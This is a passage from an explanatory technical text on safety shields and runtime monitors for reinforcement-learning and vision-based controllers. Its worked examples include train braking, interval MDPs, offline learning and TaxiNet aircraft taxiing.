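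| Environment | Learner | Crashes | Loses the lead car | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances | Without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the zero, and the disturbances caused all five crashes in the third row. But the monitored car avoided crashes mostly by braking too much, and it lost track of the lead car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but their own figures contradict this. It followed steadily from only 3.7% of the starting states, though that was more than the ordinary learner managed. The ordinary learner still crashed from 82% of the starting states after all that training, so we can learn little from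 the comparison about how a competent controller would perform without monitors.

They also tried to make better use of step 3 with a variant in which a learner outside the model earns reward for returning to states the model describes. At a disturbance rate of 5%, this variant crashed from two starting states instead of three, and at 50% from 34 instead of 41. These differences are small, and the researchers call their experiments preliminary.

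### Learning how well the brakes work

A monitor of this kind compares reality with one fixed model. A designer who is unsure how well the brakes work has to model the worst case, which makes the car or train permanently too cautious. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat such quantities as unknown parameters in the proof and narrow their possible values during operation. Platzer is a coauthor, and the proofs use the same logic.

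One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at

a = θ · u + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield stores a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

(lower bound on θ) · B − (upper bound on φ).

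For a train travelling at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², the bounds θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.1 guarantee a braking rate of 0.7 m/s², so the train needs 20² / (2 · 0.7) = 286 metres to stop. Once measurements have raised the bound on θ to 0.95 and lowered the bound on φ to 0.02, it needs only 215 metres. The shield can then let the train accelerate in places where it previously had to brake.

The bounds come from noisy measurements of the actual acceleration. Two measurements under different commands give an estimate of θ, because φ cancels out:

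θ ≈ (a₂ − a₁) / (u₂ − u₁).

The noise has a known distribution, so the program can combine many such estimates into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The designer has to prove that each rule for computing a bound is sound, and that tightening a bound never changes a state's classification from safe to unsafe. Every statistical bound uses up part of the permitted probability of error. Feng and colleagues let the agent learn how to allocate this probability, which they believe nobody had done before.

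The method also handles unknown functions. For example, if a track's slopes are unknown but their effect on the train's acceleration changes by at most k per metre, a measurement at one place bounds the effect at every other place. The bound loosens by k with each metre of distance from the measurement.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and covers every train that fits the equation. It does not cover a train whose brakes respond nonlinearly or one that runs into rain. The model treats θ as a constant, and the program only ever replaces a bound with a tighter one, so it would keep using measurements from dry rails after the rails got wet.

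### Intervals instead of single probabilities

In an MDP, the unknown quantities are the transition probabilities. A robust MDP replaces each distribution over next states with a set of distributions. The simplest version is the interval MDP, which sets lower and upper limits on each transition probability. A checker can treat it as a game in which an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the limits, and the result holds for every MDP in the set.

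Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the intervals from recorded data. If an action occurs N times in some state, each interval extends from the estimated probability by a margin of

η = √( ln(2 / δ) / (2N) )

on both sides, where δ is the permitted probability that this particular interval misses the true value. To be 95% sure of all the intervals at once, one divides 0.05 by the number of transitions. The robot's model has seven transitions out of s and m, which makes δ about 0.007. If the observed frequencies happen to match the original model exactly, the long route looks like this:

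| Recorded visits to m | Margin η | Success in the worst case | Success in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.168 | 0.739 | Almost 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.898 | Almost 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.949 | 0.996 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.965 | 0.980 |

A shield that relies on the worst case and requires 0.95 blocks the long route until the data contain about 11,000 visits to m, even though the route is safe. In a model with a million transitions, the same margin would take about 34,000 visits for every state and action that matters.

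Galesloot and colleagues work on offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment. SPIBB, an established algorithm for this setting, improves on the policy that produced the data and copies that policy wherever the data are thin. The new policy will probably get about as much reward as the old one or more, but SPIBB assumes that the old one was safe. The shield adds a separate safety requirement. Building it requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

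On four benchmarks, the shield kept the algorithm from producing unsafe policies in most cases. It also improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. However, it evaluates each state separately and does not account for risks already taken, so, like the δ-shields from Pac-Man, it does not bound the risk over a whole run.

### A risk budget for the worst case

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by extending the earlier shield in which the learner manages a risk budget. Each state still has a safety level, and the learner still assigns a level to every possible next state. But the average of the next levels must now stay within the current level for every distribution in the set.

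In the three-stage example with a bound of 0.2, the learner could take one risky action if the probabilities were known exactly, because 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. Suppose instead that the data only place each accident probability of 0.1 between 0.08 and 0.12. In the worst case, one risky action followed by the unavoidable risk of the last stage gives 0.12 + 0.88 · 0.12 = 0.226, so the shield blocks the action. It would allow the action again after additional data lowered the upper limit below about 0.1056.

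Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows exactly those policies that satisfy the bound for every MDP in the set. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues does not rule this out, because the learner again declares its risks in advance. The shield can also work on a simplified model that includes only what matters for safety.

The guarantee covers safety properties in LTL and holds with the same confidence as the intervals. In the experiments, the shielded learners stayed safe in environments with unknown probabilities, and their rewards approached high levels with more samples. Shields built from single estimated probabilities sometimes violated the bound because they left no margin for estimates that were slightly too low.

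All of this requires data, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume is available from earlier runs or from a simulator. If the data has to come from the real system, somebody must first operate it without the shield.

### Collecting the data under the shield

Brorholt and colleagues address this with adaptive shields, gathering the data during training. The learner starts with the graph of possible transitions but no probabilities. It counts the outcomes of each action, and from time to time the program turns the counts into a new model, from which PRISM computes a new shield.

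This creates a conflict between safety and exploration. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The learner then gathers no more data on it, so the interval never shrinks. In the robot's case, m would never get its 11,000 visits. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits the action, so the learner gathers more data but may cause accidents.

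A third variant uses a single smoothed estimate instead of the intervals. For example, if the robot has visited m 50 times without falling, one setting of the smoothing still gives the hole a probability of 1/53, or 1.9%. This avoids treating an unseen accident as impossible, but the shield uses an estimate based on 50 visits the same way as one based on 50,000.

The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead. If no action meets its limit, it permits every action that is nearly as safe as the safest one. Before the robot has any data, the worst case for both of its routes is almost certain failure, so even the robust shield would permit both. Protection is therefore weak in the earliest episodes and grows gradually. Like the offline shield, this one ignores accumulated risk. Brorholt and colleagues make this simplification to keep the computation tractable.

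*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also does without the graph. Its program records sequences of actions and their outcomes in a tree, then merges branches that appear to behave alike to form a small automaton. It computes a classical shield from that automaton, as for the water tank. If opening the valve caused an overflow after one sequence of actions, the shield can block that action after similar sequences that the learner has never tried.

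Early in training, the standard algorithm classifies many safe actions as unsafe because it merges two branches unless the data contradict the merge. Waga and colleagues merge branches only if a long stretch of matching behaviour supports it, and they permit untried actions. In their experiments, these changes greatly reduced the number of undesired events during training and often led to a better controller. The method does not prove safety, because the shield learns about dangers only from events that have already occurred.

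### An aircraft that steers by camera

The methods so far assume that the controller has access to the true state of the system. An aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway by camera has to estimate its state. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading, and a controller steers according to these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

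Nobody can list every picture such a camera might take or precisely model the light, weather and tarmac. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the camera and the network in the model with a table of measured error rates. For each true position, the table gives the probability of each estimate, measured on a set of test images. The table, the controller's rules and the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain that PRISM can check. The study's controller uses fixed rules, not reinforcement learning, but a trained policy could replace it because the model needs only an action for each estimate.

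A smaller taxiway shows how the calculation works. The aircraft is on the centre line, near the edge or off the taxiway. If the network reports "centre", the controller holds its course, which keeps a centred aircraft centred but takes one near the edge off the taxiway. If the network reports "edge", the controller steers across, which brings an aircraft near the edge back to the centre but moves a centred one to the edge. Let the network be wrong in 5% of pictures from the centre and 10% of pictures from the edge. The chain then has these transitions:

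| From | To centre | To edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

A single error is harmless, but two in a row end the run. The probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps is 13%. The network's accuracy alone is not enough to calculate this probability, which also depends on how the controller reacts to an error and where the aircraft is when the next error occurs.

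The TaxiNet study computes the same kind of probability for both requirements and plots the results without listing the values. It also adds a run-time guard that checks whether the network's answer for each picture is likely to be reliable. Acting only on answers that pass this check makes the system safer, but whenever one fails, the aircraft needs another picture or a safe way to stop. Suppose the error rates among accepted pictures on the small taxiway are 1% and 2%, and a new picture immediately replaces each rejected one. The probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps then drops from 13% to 0.6%.

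### When the error rates change

These probabilities hold only if the network makes errors as often in operation as it did on the test images. If rain doubles both error rates on the small taxiway, the probability that the aircraft leaves it rises from 13% to 42%. PRISM would still compute 13%, just as it would still compute 0.972 for the robot.

The chain also treats errors in successive pictures as independent given the aircraft's true position. Real errors can have a lasting cause, such as glare from a low sun. If glare that spoils one picture also spoils the next half the time, the error rate at the edge of the taxiway is 50% rather than the 10% measured on the test images, because the aircraft reaches the edge only through an error. The probability that it leaves the taxiway within 30 steps is then 51%.

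*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the single error rates with confidence intervals, which account for the uncertainty from limited data and turn the loop into an interval MDP. The data come from complete runs of the system instead of separate images. These runs have to come from the same distribution of environments as later operation, so an interval measured in dry weather gives no guarantee in rain.

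Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid error rates altogether by leaving the network out and computing which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. They first check the controller and the aircraft's motion with perfect estimates, to find faults unrelated to the camera. Then they work backwards from the violations, much as in the water-tank game, and remove every estimate that could lead to one. The remaining estimates form the weakest assumption, which means that a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

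On the small taxiway, an aircraft that starts in the centre is safe exactly as long as "edge" reports come in pairs. The first report in a pair is wrong and moves the aircraft to the edge; the second is correct and brings it back to the centre. It is infeasible to prove that a network always behaves this way on real camera images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the estimates during operation. If "centre" follows the first report of a pair, the monitor has to stop the aircraft before the controller acts.

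This works in any weather and however often the network errs, provided that the models of the controller and the aircraft are right and that stopping is safe. The error rates affect only how often the monitor has to intervene. The researchers estimate from measured error rates that, on the small taxiway, the monitor would stop the aircraft within 30 steps in 13% of runs in dry weather and 42% in rain.
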